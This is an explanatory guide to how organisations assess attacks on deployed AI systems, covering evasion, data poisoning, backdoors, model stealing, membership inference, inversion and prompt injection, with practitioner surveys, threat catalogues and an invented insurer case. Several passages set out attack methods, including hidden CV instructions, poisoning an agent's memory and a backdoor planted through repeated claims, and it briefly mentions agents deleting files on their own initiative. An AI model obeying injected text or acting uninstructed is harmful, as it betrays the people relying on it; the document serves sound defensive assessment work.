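# How organisations assess external attacks on the AI systems they deploy

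## What external attacks on AI systems are

Businesses use AI to filter email, score loan applications, check identity documents and answer customers, and a growing number let it carry out whole tasks on their computers. Each of these systems is built around a model, a program that gets its behaviour from examples. Developers train the model by feeding it data and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit. Once in use, a model also draws on other data, runs inside other software and often has its own accounts and tools. The term "deployed AI system" covers the model and all of these.

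An external attack is a deliberate attempt by someone outside the organisation to manipulate its AI system, copy it or extract data from it. The attacks described here exploit the way a model learns from data and responds to inputs, so unlike someone using a stolen password, the attacker may not have to break into anything. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), compiled for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard catalogue of these attacks. It does not cover break-ins to the surrounding computers, which fall under ordinary cybersecurity.

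### Attacks that make a model go wrong

In evasion, someone alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial input, and the change can be too small for a person to notice. For example, a company might use a model that recognises bank logos to spot phishing pages, the fake log-in screens that criminals build to collect passwords. If a fraudster blurs or crops the logo a little, the model can let the page through while customers still recognise their bank. Attackers on a commercial detector used this method, with cropping, masking and blurring and no advanced mathematics.

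Evasion requires control over what goes into the system, which anyone who can send the company an email, a photograph or a claim form already has. Knowledge of the model helps, because an attacker who knows its internals can calculate an effective change to the input. An attacker without that knowledge can send test inputs and observe the outputs, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An adversarial input that works on one model often works on another, so an attacker can also develop the attack on a different model. The harm comes from the single wrong decision and any fraud or intrusion that follows, while the model itself is unchanged.

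In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, so that it later performs badly or as the attacker wishes. Sudhakar (2024), in *Subverting AI's Intellect*, describes someone who gets into the training data of an email filter and relabels some phishing messages as "legitimate". The filter learns the mistake when the company next retrains it. The attacker needs a way to alter the training data, which outsiders can have where a model keeps learning from what users send it, or where developers gather training data from public web pages that others can edit. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires this access, and the real cases they list all involved models that kept learning after release. The harm ranges from a general loss of accuracy to errors on a few chosen targets.

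A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes the model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears, such as a small white square in an image or a particular phrase in a text. Suppose a firm downloads a model to read supplier invoices, and an attacker has tampered with it. The model handles ordinary invoices correctly but approves any invoice with a certain mark beside the total, whatever the amount. The attacker needs access twice, once to plant the backdoor (in the training data, the code or a model that a supplier passes on) and once to present the trigger to the working system. The firm's accuracy tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, and so are unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Further training by the buyer may not remove it, as researchers have found backdoors that survived such training.

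### Attacks that copy a model or extract its data

The next three attacks leave the model working normally. What the owner loses is confidentiality.

Model stealing means copying a model by querying it many times and learning from its answers. For example, a firm might sell property valuations through an online service. A rival with only a customer's access could submit thousands of addresses, record the prices returned and train its own model on them. Researchers have shown that an exact copy is out of reach, but a thief rarely wants one, since a model that performs about as well is enough to compete with. The owner may lose its investment, and the attacker can also study a good copy at leisure to prepare evasion attacks on the original.

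In a membership inference attack, an attacker finds out whether a particular record was in the training data. The attack works because models usually fit the examples they trained on better than new ones, so an unusually confident answer is a hint that the record was included. The harm depends on what being in the data implies. If a group of clinics trains a model only on patients with one rare disease and lets outside doctors query it, anyone who can query the model and already holds a person's record can test whether that person was among the patients, and a positive result discloses the diagnosis. A positive result would disclose almost nothing if the model were trained on every household in a city.

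Model inversion is the reconstruction of training data from a model's outputs. The obvious business case is a door-entry system that recognises employees' faces: by querying it, an attacker may be able to build up a picture that resembles one of them. Resembles is the right word. Vassilev and colleagues note that inversion yields images similar to those in the training set and cannot directly reconstruct the training data. A likeness of an identifiable person is still a breach of privacy. Language models can leak more literally, because they memorise some passages word for word, and the right opening words sometimes bring out an email address or a telephone number. (Lists of attacks do not always agree on where inversion belongs. Sudhakar puts it under data poisoning, although inversion changes neither the data nor the model.)

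### Prompt injection

The language models behind chatbots receive their input as a single piece of text, called the prompt. The business writes the first part, with instructions on how the model should behave, and the customer's question or a document follows. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions.

In the direct form, the attacker is the user. For example, an online shop tells its chatbot to keep its discount rules private, and a customer types a message that gets the chatbot to print them. The attacker needs only the chat window. Using a small set of fixed queries, researchers recovered more than 60% of such hidden instructions for some combinations of model and dataset. Leaked text is often a minor embarrassment, but an attack matters more when the chatbot can see customer records or issue refunds.

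The indirect form hides the instructions in content that the model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose software uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The attacker needs no account on the system, only a way to place text where the model will read it, so almost anybody could attempt this against a system that reads incoming email or web pages. The victim is usually the person using the system.

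The harm from prompt injection depends on what the model can do. An AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps and can use tools and accounts, might forward confidential emails or run code on an attacker's behalf. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, as if the attacker had direct access to the same tools. He also doubts that anyone will ever fix the problem completely. He compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. He therefore advises organisations to reduce the likelihood or impact of prompt injection, and to consider not using a language model where a system cannot tolerate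 the remaining risk.

### What surveys mix in with these attacks

When a company reports an "AI attack" or an "AI incident", it often means something else.

An AI-enabled attack uses AI as a tool, whatever its target. For example, a criminal who clones a finance director's voice and calls the accounts department is attacking people and payment rules, and the company could be a victim without owning any AI. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 treats securing AI systems and thwarting AI-enabled cyberattacks as separate areas of work, but the two can overlap. Someone who presents a computer-generated face to a face-recognition check is using AI to attack AI, which also counts as evasion.

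Shadow AI means AI tools that employees use without the organisation's approval. A salesperson who pastes a client list into an unapproved chatbot may cause a serious data leak, but this is not an attack. The remedies also differ: approved tools, clear rules, and limits on who can export client data. Shadow AI is still relevant to external attacks because a security team cannot assess a tool it does not know about.

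A model that misprices a house because the market has moved has failed by accident, without an attacker, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude such flaws from their catalogue. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, found that the 139 practitioners they surveyed conflated benign failures with those caused by an attacker. "Security" usually means protecting the AI system from malicious outsiders, while "safety" means protecting outsiders from the AI system.

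Agents make the line harder to draw, since an agent can do something that looks hostile with no attacker involved. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains a workable test. The three US agencies call an agent's action "uninstructed" if neither its operator nor any adversarial source directed it. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they treat actions that result from a prompt injection or a planted backdoor as instructed. An agent that deletes files because a hidden line in an email told it to has therefore suffered an attack, while one that deletes them on its own initiative has malfunctioned. NIST may organise its own guidance along similar lines. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a plan for one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a second on misuse,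 malfunction and unintended actions. (Readers who look these documents up will find "super intelligence" where they expect "AI", as that is now the US administration's term.)

### Why the risk is hard to estimate

The risk of an attack combines the probability that it succeeds with the damage it does if it succeeds. Both matter, because customers may try to trick a shop's chatbot every day and cost the shop almost nothing, while a backdoor in a payment system may be very unlikely but ruinous. Insurers have long records of both quantities for burst pipes and stolen laptops, but estimates for attacks on AI are mostly guesswork.

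One reason is the shortage of public cases. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026), which drew on 23 experts from universities and industry, describes an extensive research literature but relatively few documented incidents in operation. It attributes this to attackers overwhelmingly preferring cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords. That is plausible, and it would mean that many of these attacks really are unlikely. But there would also be few known cases if victims failed to notice attacks or kept quiet about them, and counting the cases cannot settle which explanation is right. The paper also reports that incidents are increasing, and recommends preparing for the sophisticated attacks anyway because their potential impact is high.

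Attacks on AI systems are easy to miss because they can look like ordinary errors. A misread invoice may come from a bad scan or a careful forgery. Backdoors can be even harder to detect. Researchers have shown that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. Someone stealing a model can look like a heavy user. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 raised the same difficulty, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Conventional monitoring may miss a prompt injection, and investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because an AI system can give different outputs under similar conditions.

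Attack methods also change quickly, so estimates go out of date. Researchers have repeatedly published defences against evasion that others soon defeated; one team got round 13 of them. NIST (2026) released a new draft of its attack catalogue on 9 November, twenty months after the previous edition, focusing on attacks against agents. In June, NIST (2026) had announced a mathematical proof, based on Gödel's reasoning about the limits of formal systems, in support of continuous monitoring and updating as the security model for AI. The categories of attack are also unsettled. *SoK: PIAtlas*, a 2026 survey of prompt injection, finds that the three best-known lists of threats share little beyond the split between direct and indirect injection. None of the more than 20 public datasets it covers uses a standard set of attack types, so figures from two of them may not measure the same thing.

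### The steps of an assessment

Assessors begin with the system itself. They write a threat model, which sets out who might attack, what they want, what they can reach and what they know. From this they work out the system's exposure, meaning how far an attacker has the access that each attack needs. This rules out many attacks. The assessors can then compare their view with that of practitioners, such as those in the 28 organisations that Microsoft researchers interviewed in 2020, and with large surveys of executives and security staff, although mixed-up categories distort these surveys the most. They also need to check opinions against AI security incidents, the recorded events in which someone deliberately compromised an AI system. The organisation then carries out red teaming, in which it attacks its own system, with permission, to find weaknesses, and uses the results to help rank the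 remaining risks. Finally, management decides whether to deploy the system and which data, tools and accounts it can access.

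## Working out which attacks can reach a system

Someone has to be responsible for the assessment. Usually a data team builds or buys the model, the IT department runs the software around it, and a business unit relies on the results, so each can assume that another has thought about attackers. The person responsible doesn't have to be an AI specialist, but needs the authority to get answers from all three and to delay a launch if the answers are bad.

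The owner's first task is to list the AI systems in use. Bought-in models are easier to miss than those the company trained itself because they often arrive as a feature of another product, such as a CV screener in the recruitment software or an assistant that a supplier adds to the email program. The list should also include shadow AI, as far as the owner can find it. Agents need a fuller entry. According to Reed Smith's *Interagency AI agent guidance risks and best practices*, a law firm's summary of government advice, each agent in a group has its own language model, input stream, tools, permissions, external data sources, memory and output stream, which would make good column headings for the list.

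In an invented example, an insurer's list contains two systems that deserve a full assessment. System A, a fraud classifier, scores each claim for signs of fraud. Claims with a high score go to an investigator, and the insurer pays the rest quickly. Every month the insurer retrains System A on new claims, treating those it paid without dispute as honest. System B is an assistant that runs on a supplier's language model. It reads claimants' emails, looks up their records, keeps notes on each case and can issue payments of up to £500 without an employee's approval.

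### Questions for the threat model

Researchers usually describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capabilities, where capabilities are the things that the attacker can alter. A company can rarely find out what a stranger knows. It can find out what its own system lets strangers do, so most of the useful questions are about access:

- Who can add to the training data? Data poisoning depends on this. The answer should cover public sources as well as the company's own database.
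- Who can query the model, and how often? Model stealing depends on repeated queries, as does evasion by an attacker who cannot see inside the model. A limit per account does little against someone who can open fifty accounts.
- What outputs do they see? An exact fraud score would let a claimant adjust a false claim little by little and watch the score fall. A message that the claim is "under review" gives away much less.
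- What outside content does the system read? Every email, attachment or web page is a possible route for indirect prompt injection.
- What tools and accounts can it use? This sets the limit on the damage that an attacker can do after taking control.
- Which suppliers stand behind it? A supplier may provide the model, the data, the code or the connections to other software, and could pass on a backdoor in any of them.

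The owner then asks who would want to use each way in and whether the gain would justify the effort. A claimant with a false claim has an obvious reason to fool System A, and a gang that makes its living from false claims has the patience to do it repeatedly. A rival insurer might like a copy of the model, but would probably find it cheaper to train one on its own claims.

### How much access outsiders have in practice

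Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. This survey is separate from the group's earlier one of 139 practitioners. The researchers recruited through social media, LinkedIn and online communities for AI engineers between April and July 2023, and left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Respondents each described one project in an anonymous questionnaire of 43 questions, including whether a third party could reach the training data, submit inputs, see outputs or get hold of the model. Just over half of respondents had models in production.

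The researchers then compared the answers with the access that the six most studied attacks need. The previous section covered five of them. The sixth, property inference, means working out some characteristic of the training data from the model's internal numbers.

| Attack | What an outsider needs | Respondents whose system allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Access to the training data | 6.6% |
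| Backdoor | Access to the training data and the ability to submit inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, knowing the model's internals | The model and the ability to submit inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion, without that knowledge | The ability to submit inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | The ability to submit inputs and see outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | The ability to submit inputs and see outputs | 37.3% |
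| Property inference | The model's internal numbers | 4.8% |

These are shares of all 271 respondents. A quarter of them left at least one of the main access questions blank, so the true shares may be higher. Access also tended to be all or nothing. About a third of respondents let third parties both submit inputs and see the results, and a quarter gave them no access.

The low figures for poisoning and backdoors count only direct access to the finished training data. Among respondents who kept that data closed, fewer than half used no public data, and a tenth took more than three quarters of it from public sources. Of all respondents, 48.1% took a third-party model, which could already contain a backdoor, and trained it further on their own data. An assessor who checked only who could access the database would miss attacks through public data and third-party models.

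The main criticism in the survey is that academic studies overestimate what attackers can do. Of 16 poisoning papers that an earlier review covered, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Grosse and colleagues estimate that fewer than 11% of their respondents took that share of their data from public sources, and 30% took none. This is reassuring for a company that trains a small model on its own records, but less so for language models. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*, an article on a 2026 report by the technology company Cisco, mentions research in which 250 poisoned documents, a tiny share of a language model's training text, were enough to implant a backdoor.

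The mismatch over queries is more debatable. In most of the papers on evasion without inside knowledge, the attack needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range, but these attacks would also work on systems that allow more queries. About 24% of respondents allowed more than 1,000, including the roughly 16% who set no limit. A further 16% allowed some queries but fewer than 100, and few published attacks would work within that limit. Of the 40 papers on model stealing, only 5 describe attacks that would.

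Some real systems don't fit any of the settings researchers usually study. In 7.4% of cases, outsiders could submit inputs but saw no outputs, which is roughly the position of a claimant dealing with System A. In about a tenth, they could see outputs but not choose the inputs. There is little research on attacks under either condition, so an assessor can't simply look up how well such attacks work.

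Companies do not seem to have set these limits with attackers in mind. Respondents who knew more about security, or about AI security, gave outsiders no more or less access than the others. Respondents who knew more about AI took less of their training data from public sources, as did companies with more advanced AI projects. The researchers suggest access may depend on things they did not ask about, such as the business model.

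The percentages are a poor guide to any one company. The respondents were volunteers, mostly from Europe and North America, and fewer than 5% worked in finance or insurance. They could report only the routes they knew about. The survey also predates the spread of agents, and prompt injection was not among the six attacks. For a business that deals with the public, though, the biggest problem is that the questionnaire counted clients as people within the company, not as third parties. The insurer could truthfully have answered that no third party can reach System A's training data, although every customer who makes a claim adds to it.

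### How agents widen exposure

A classifier such as System A takes in one claim and gives out one score, whereas an agent works through a series of steps and may read something new or use another tool at each one. In May 2026 six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US warned in joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), that tools, external data sources and memory can each introduce weaknesses. In one of their examples, an attacker puts a prompt injection in a phishing email, and an agent that monitors the inbox downloads malware without any employee clicking on anything.

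An agent chooses among its tools while it is running, so its past behaviour is a weak guide to what an attacker could make it do. Pustozerova and colleagues compare agents with Android apps, which often request more permissions than they use. The threat model should list every tool the agent could call, including those it has never needed. It should also record whose permissions the agent works with, since some agents have their own account and others act with a particular user's rights. If System B worked through a claims manager's login, anyone who took control of it could do whatever the manager can.

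Memory lets an attack outlast the message that carried it. The security company Invicti points out in its *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that an injection in an agent's permanent memory affects every later session that draws on it. Suppose an email persuades System B to add "documents verified" to its notes on a case. Three weeks later the same claimant sends an ordinary request for payment, and System B pays. An investigator who looked only at the second email would find nothing wrong with it. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for keeping logs, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone recognises an attack built up in small steps.

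Connecting an AI system to other software and agents can expose it to attacks from people the company has never dealt with. A Help Net Security article describes a case in which an attacker posted a problem report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An agent read the report through a connector, followed the instructions hidden in it and leaked data from private projects. In another case, an add-on that imitated an email tool secretly copied outgoing messages to an attacker. The article also gives a hypothetical example in which a compromised research agent slips instructions into its report, and a second agent relies on the report and makes trades that nobody wanted.

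Checking each agent separately would not reveal that last problem, because every part may work as intended while the combination is open to attack. For agents that connect to anonymous people or to their services or agents, *When AI agents interact*, from Australia's National AI Centre, recommends assuming that somebody might attack or manipulate your agent and limiting what it can reach inside the organisation. Few companies seem ready to do this. Cisco found that most organisations planned to use agents, but only 29% said they were prepared to secure them.

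### What the catalogues offer

An assessor who has mapped the ways into a system can use a published catalogue to look for attacks missing from the map. Three such catalogues are widely used.

The NIST catalogue, by Vassilev and colleagues, is the most useful source for deciding which attacks apply. It has one list for predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, and another for generative AI, which produces text or images, so System A falls under the first and System B under the second. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, which are close to the questions in a threat model. Each attack has a code, so assessors can be sure they mean the same one, though NIST has flagged an error on one of the two pages that list the codes. The catalogue presents its terms as a starting point and does not set an acceptable level of risk,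 because that depends on the use. The March 2025 edition covers agents in less than a page, a gap that the November 2026 draft is meant to fill.

MITRE ATLAS, a public database run by the US non-profit MITRE, focuses more on how attackers proceed. It divides attacks into tactics, such as getting in or stealing data, and lists the techniques attackers use for each one. The September 2025 version contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). Those counts are now out of date, because MITRE has moved to monthly releases and greatly expanded its coverage of agents (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026). An assessor can use ATLAS to follow an attack step by step and ask where the company could stop it. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense did this for OpenClaw, an open-source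 agent. Its *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation* (2026) maps attacks on the agent to ATLAS techniques and identifies the "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on.

ATLAS also has a field for the level of evidence behind a technique. "Feasible" means that it has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. This is a quick way to separate laboratory results from live threats. The field doesn't measure frequency, since a technique that attackers have used once gets the same label as one they use every day.

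The third catalogue comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit. In August 2026 OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its ten most serious risks for applications that use large language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists them in order. The first five are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, weaknesses in the supply chain, and poisoning. The other five are unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of a model's hidden instructions and other context, flaws in the indexes that a model searches for documents, and careless handling of the model's output. Excessive agency means that a system has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. Unbounded consumption includes an attack that the survey of practitioners did not cover, in which someone runs up the owner's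 computing bill with requests that take far more computing to answer than to send.

OWASP used to rank these risks by practitioners' votes alone. This time, according to Invicti, votes counted for three quarters of the ranking and incident data for one quarter. The project collected 7,714 incidents and could classify 6,639 of them. The most awkward mismatch between the two was over the top entry, prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because security teams defend against it so heavily that few successful attacks reach the public databases. That may well be true, but the same argument could be used to dismiss a low count for almost any risk.

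No catalogue gives the rate at which attacks happen. Even with the OWASP data, estimating a probability from incidents would require the number of systems in use. The catalogues also cannot include the assessor's own customers, payment limits or possible losses. The OWASP list covers only language models, so an insurer that relied on it would never assess the fraud classifier. Some of its entries, such as misinformation, often involve no attacker. OWASP published a separate top ten for agents in December 2025, which recommends using the two lists together. A company with a mixture of systems will probably need the NIST catalogue to decide what applies and the others to fill in the detail.

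### Looking beyond the model and the supplier

An assessment that covers only the AI model can miss attacks on the system around it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that attackers exploit the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is AI. It cites a review of published work on red teaming which suggests that specialists tend to test either the AI or the conventional software. None of the 69 papers on conventional red teams mentioned attacking an AI component. All 99 papers on AI red teams did, but none reported scanning the surrounding software for weaknesses or breaking into it. Published papers are an imperfect record of what companies do, but the split probably reflects how the two groups train.

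The insurer could make the same mistake by testing at length whether System B obeys hidden instructions while ignoring the account that releases the money. Someone who steals that account's password doesn't need prompt injection. Sinha and colleagues also point out that, conversely, engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts by putting the right controls around them. A model that anyone can fool may be acceptable if it can't do much when fooled.

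A supplier can test the model it sells, but it may not know that the insurer has connected the model to a payment system, and it did not choose the £500 limit. A company that buys its AI may therefore be wrong to assume that the supplier has dealt with security. Suppliers also depend on other suppliers. In the 2023 survey 88.8% of respondents used open-source code, and Help Net Security notes that a downloaded model file can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads it. The Australian agency advises validating third-party tools, integrations and dependencies before deployment, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. The owner should at least ask whether the supplier trains its models on customers' inputs, who can change the model without notice, and how soon the supplier would report an incident.

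### The insurer's exposure

With these questions answered, the insurer can go through the attacks one at a time.

| Attack | System A, the fraud classifier | System B, the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Yes. Claimants choose the wording, amounts and photographs. They see only a quick payment or a delay, and can make few attempts. | Yes. A doctored photograph or invoice could mislead it, though giving it instructions may be easier. |
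| Data poisoning | Yes, slowly. False claims that the insurer pays become examples of honest ones. | Not through the insurer, which does not train the model. The supplier's training data is out of its sight. |
| Backdoor | Possible. Claimants can both add training examples and present a trigger later. | Only through a supplier. Anyone who knew the trigger could send it by email. |
| Model stealing | Barely. Claimants see no scores and can make few claims. | Partly. Claimants can send many emails and study the replies, but most of what they would copy is the supplier's model. |
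| Membership inference | Barely, for lack of scores. A success would reveal only that someone had made a claim. | No. None of the insurer's records are in the training data. |
| Model inversion | Barely, for lack of scores. | No, for the same reason. |
| Prompt injection | No. It scores claims and does not follow written instructions. | Yes. Anyone with an email address can send it text. |

The backdoor in System A is the least obvious entry. A gang could file many small, genuine claims that all name the same repair shop. As the insurer paid them, System A might learn to treat the shop's name as a sign that a claim is honest, and the gang could then put the name on a large false claim. This takes money and patience and may not work, but System A gives every customer both kinds of access, which the 2023 survey found few systems give third parties.

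An attacker does not have to be a claimant to reach System B. An honest customer might forward a garage's invoice that contains hidden instructions, and System B would read them along with the price. Personal data is also more exposed than the "no" entries suggest, because System B can look up claim records. An attacker who controls it could ask for those records without reconstructing training data.

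The two systems also affect each other, which separate threat models would miss. System A learns from claims the insurer has paid, and System B can pay claims. If a prompt injection gets System B to pay a false claim, the insurer loses up to £500, and the next retraining trains System A to treat similar claims as honest.

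## How practitioners rank the attacks and why

Once assessors have worked out which attacks can reach their system, they can compare their view with those of other people who build and secure AI. Researchers have been asking such people about attacks since 2020, usually in small studies. None of the older studies asked about prompt injection, so their rankings are largely out of date. Their findings about how practitioners reason have remained more relevant, and interviews published in 2026 show some of the same mistakes.

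### Which attack would do the most damage

The first of these studies, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), came from Microsoft and drew on interviews with 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each organisation, the researchers spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. They went through a list of eleven attacks and asked which one would affect the organisation most.

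| Attack | Votes |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion | 4 |
| Backdoor | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Evasion (the paper uses "adversarial examples") | 2 |
| Five other attacks | 0 |

The votes add up to 29, although only 28 organisations took part and each could choose one attack. Poisoning would still lead without the extra vote.

The interviewers asked which attack would do the most damage, so organisations that chose poisoning did not necessarily expect it to happen. This may explain part of the gap between the ranking and the access that attackers have in practice. Evasion got only two votes, although the 2023 survey found that outsiders had the access it needs far more often than they had direct access to training data. An assessor who used the 2020 ranking to set priorities would start with an attack that few outsiders have the access to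 carry out.

Publicity probably influenced the rankings too. In 2016 Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to post abuse within a day of its release. One financial company mentioned Tay when explaining its worry about poisoning, and the researchers suspect Tay influenced others. A bank worried more about client and staff data, and a retailer about someone reverse-engineering its algorithm. Nobody chose attacks on the supply chain or software dependencies, although 10 of the organisations rented their machine learning as a cloud service and 16 built it with ready-made toolkits.

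When Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners two to three years after the Microsoft interviews, poisoning was again the attack that caused most concern. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still cites this older research for the contrast between practitioners, who worry about poisoning and model theft, and academics, who mostly study evasion. In 2020, a security analyst told Kumar and colleagues that the main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Grosse and colleagues did not find that attitude among their later respondents, though they were still very concerned about ordinary security.

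The Microsoft sample was also unusual. It included no start-ups, most of the organisations were based in the US or Europe, and 10 of the 28 were cybersecurity companies.

### How many had seen an attack

Grosse and colleagues also asked their 139 respondents about experience. They recruited unpaid respondents through their own contacts, social media and direct messages in online communities for AI engineers. Nine people looked at the anonymous questionnaire and declined, most often because they felt that they knew too little or that the subject did not concern them. The sample therefore probably overrepresents people who take these attacks seriously. It also includes up to 35 academics who had never worked in industry.

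Before mentioning any attack, the researchers asked respondents for the most pressing security challenges in their daily work with AI. They then sorted the replies by topic, and a reply could count under several. Data came up 52 times, often in phrases as vague as "data security". Ordinary security, such as access control, came up 35 times and attacks specific to machine learning only 21 times. Among individual attacks, poisoning again came first, but only seven replies mentioned it. Three mentioned evasion and one mentioned model stealing.

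Twenty-four respondents (17.3%) had seen someone circumvent an AI-based system or workflow, but only five (3.6% of the sample) described an attack specific to machine learning. Of the other 19, nine gave no usable description, six described data breaches that may have had nothing to do with a model, and four described ordinary attacks, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

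Even some of those five are doubtful. Two concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The third report contains little detail beyond the claim that someone had retrained a system to give false outputs. The remaining two are clearer. In one, job applicants spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. In the other, employees of a partner company who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

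The true number could also be higher than five. Answering a later question, one respondent described users who tested different comments to learn what triggered the company's spam and abuse filters, then shared the results so that others could get past them. The respondent gave this as an example of membership inference, but it is clearly preparation for evasion. Respondents also could not report attacks they had not noticed.

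Of the respondents, 17.2% thought an attack on their AI systems was likely or very likely in the next 12 months, and 49.6% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. People who expected an attack were more concerned about poisoning and evasion. Those who had already seen a circumvention were not significantly more concerned about any particular attack, perhaps because so few of the circumventions involved one.

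### The reasons people gave

The respondents' reasoning is the most useful part of the survey. Grosse and colleagues described each attack in two sentences without naming it. Respondents rated each attack on a four-point scale from "irrelevant" to "very relevant" and could explain their answer in their own words. Two researchers coded the explanations separately and counted only the codes on which they agreed.

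| Attack | Why it is relevant | Why it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 69 replies: it matters in our application (10), it harms the model's performance (9) | 51 replies: no outside access to the data (14), does not fit our use (9), doubts about the attacker (8) |
| Evasion | 54 replies: it harms performance (11), it leads to wrong decisions (4), it is easy to do (4) | 49 replies: no outside access to the inputs (11), does not fit our use (10), doubts about the attacker (7) |
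| Membership inference | 45 replies: data breach (21), breach of regulations (3), leak of business information (3) | 45 replies: does not fit our use (10), data not sensitive (9), no way to query the model (3) |
| Model stealing | 45 replies: loss of intellectual property (8), profit for a competitor (5), financial loss (4) | 40 replies: does not fit our use (13), no way to query the model (7), hard to do (4) |

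Practitioners worried about poisoning and evasion mainly because of the effect on the model, and about model stealing because of the effect on the business. A few also worried that poisoned data would bias a model, or that managers would make bad decisions based on its advice. Practitioners mentioned data breaches 21 times as a concern about membership inference, which probably overstates that risk because the attack does not give the attacker the records themselves.

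As a control, the researchers included a threat they had made up, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Some respondents said they were highly concerned about it, but as a group they rated it significantly less relevant than each of the real attacks. So the ratings carry some information, but a few people will apparently call any threat relevant if a researcher describes it to them. This matters when a survey reports that a small minority worries about an exotic threat.

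Concern varied less by sector than one might expect. Respondents from IT security companies were more concerned than others about backdoors, evasion and membership inference. Those from healthcare were no more concerned than others about membership inference, even though a successful attack can disclose a diagnosis. The sample included only 18 people from healthcare, so the researchers warn that the test may have missed a real difference.

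### Confusing attacks on the model with break-ins

Interviews show what lies behind some of these answers. For Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, 15 people from European start-ups drew their AI systems and marked where an attacker might strike. The researchers had approached two multinationals as well, but both refused after an internal risk assessment. (Bieringer and Grosse also led the survey of 139, so the two studies are not entirely independent.)

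The participants knew machine learning well, but when they discussed attacks on it, many switched to ordinary computer security, sometimes within a sentence. One started reasoning about evasion and ended up asking whether the attacker would know the company's access keys. Another thought membership inference required logging in to the company's computers. A third took "backdoor" to mean malicious code in a software library, a real but different danger. A fourth believed a poisoner would first have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure, even though the participant's own users uploaded the data.

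All these participants imagined an attacker breaking into their systems, although many of the attacks don't require a break-in. Anyone who makes this assumption will rely on passwords and firewalls and conclude that the model is safe.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, found the same mistake. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers hired through a freelancing website, with no mention of security in the advertisement. Nearly half had never heard of attacks on machine learning. One participant's company sold access to its models over the internet. Any customer could have tried evasion, but the participant thought it required getting deep inside the company's systems and changing its data, so he saw little to worry about. A second participant worked with sensitive financial data and let clients query the models. He relied on the security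 team as a first line of defence, although a dishonest client with a valid account would not have to get past that team.

Practitioners often see more of the system an attacker would face than academics do. Researchers usually study a single model, whereas many of Bieringer and colleagues' participants described a chain of steps, sometimes with several models, inside a larger product. This broad view made it harder for some of them to identify specific threats, which an organisation needs to do to decide what to fix first. One participant, asked where threats came from, replied that they were everywhere.

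### What knowledge changes

Lack of exposure to the subject explains much of this confusion. Mink and colleagues' participants learned what their projects, employers and courses required, which almost never included attacks on models. Compulsory security training covered passwords and phishing. Some had come across the subject only by chance, in a podcast or on social media. The exception was a defence contractor who saw such attacks "all the time" and had to convince his suppliers that they were real.

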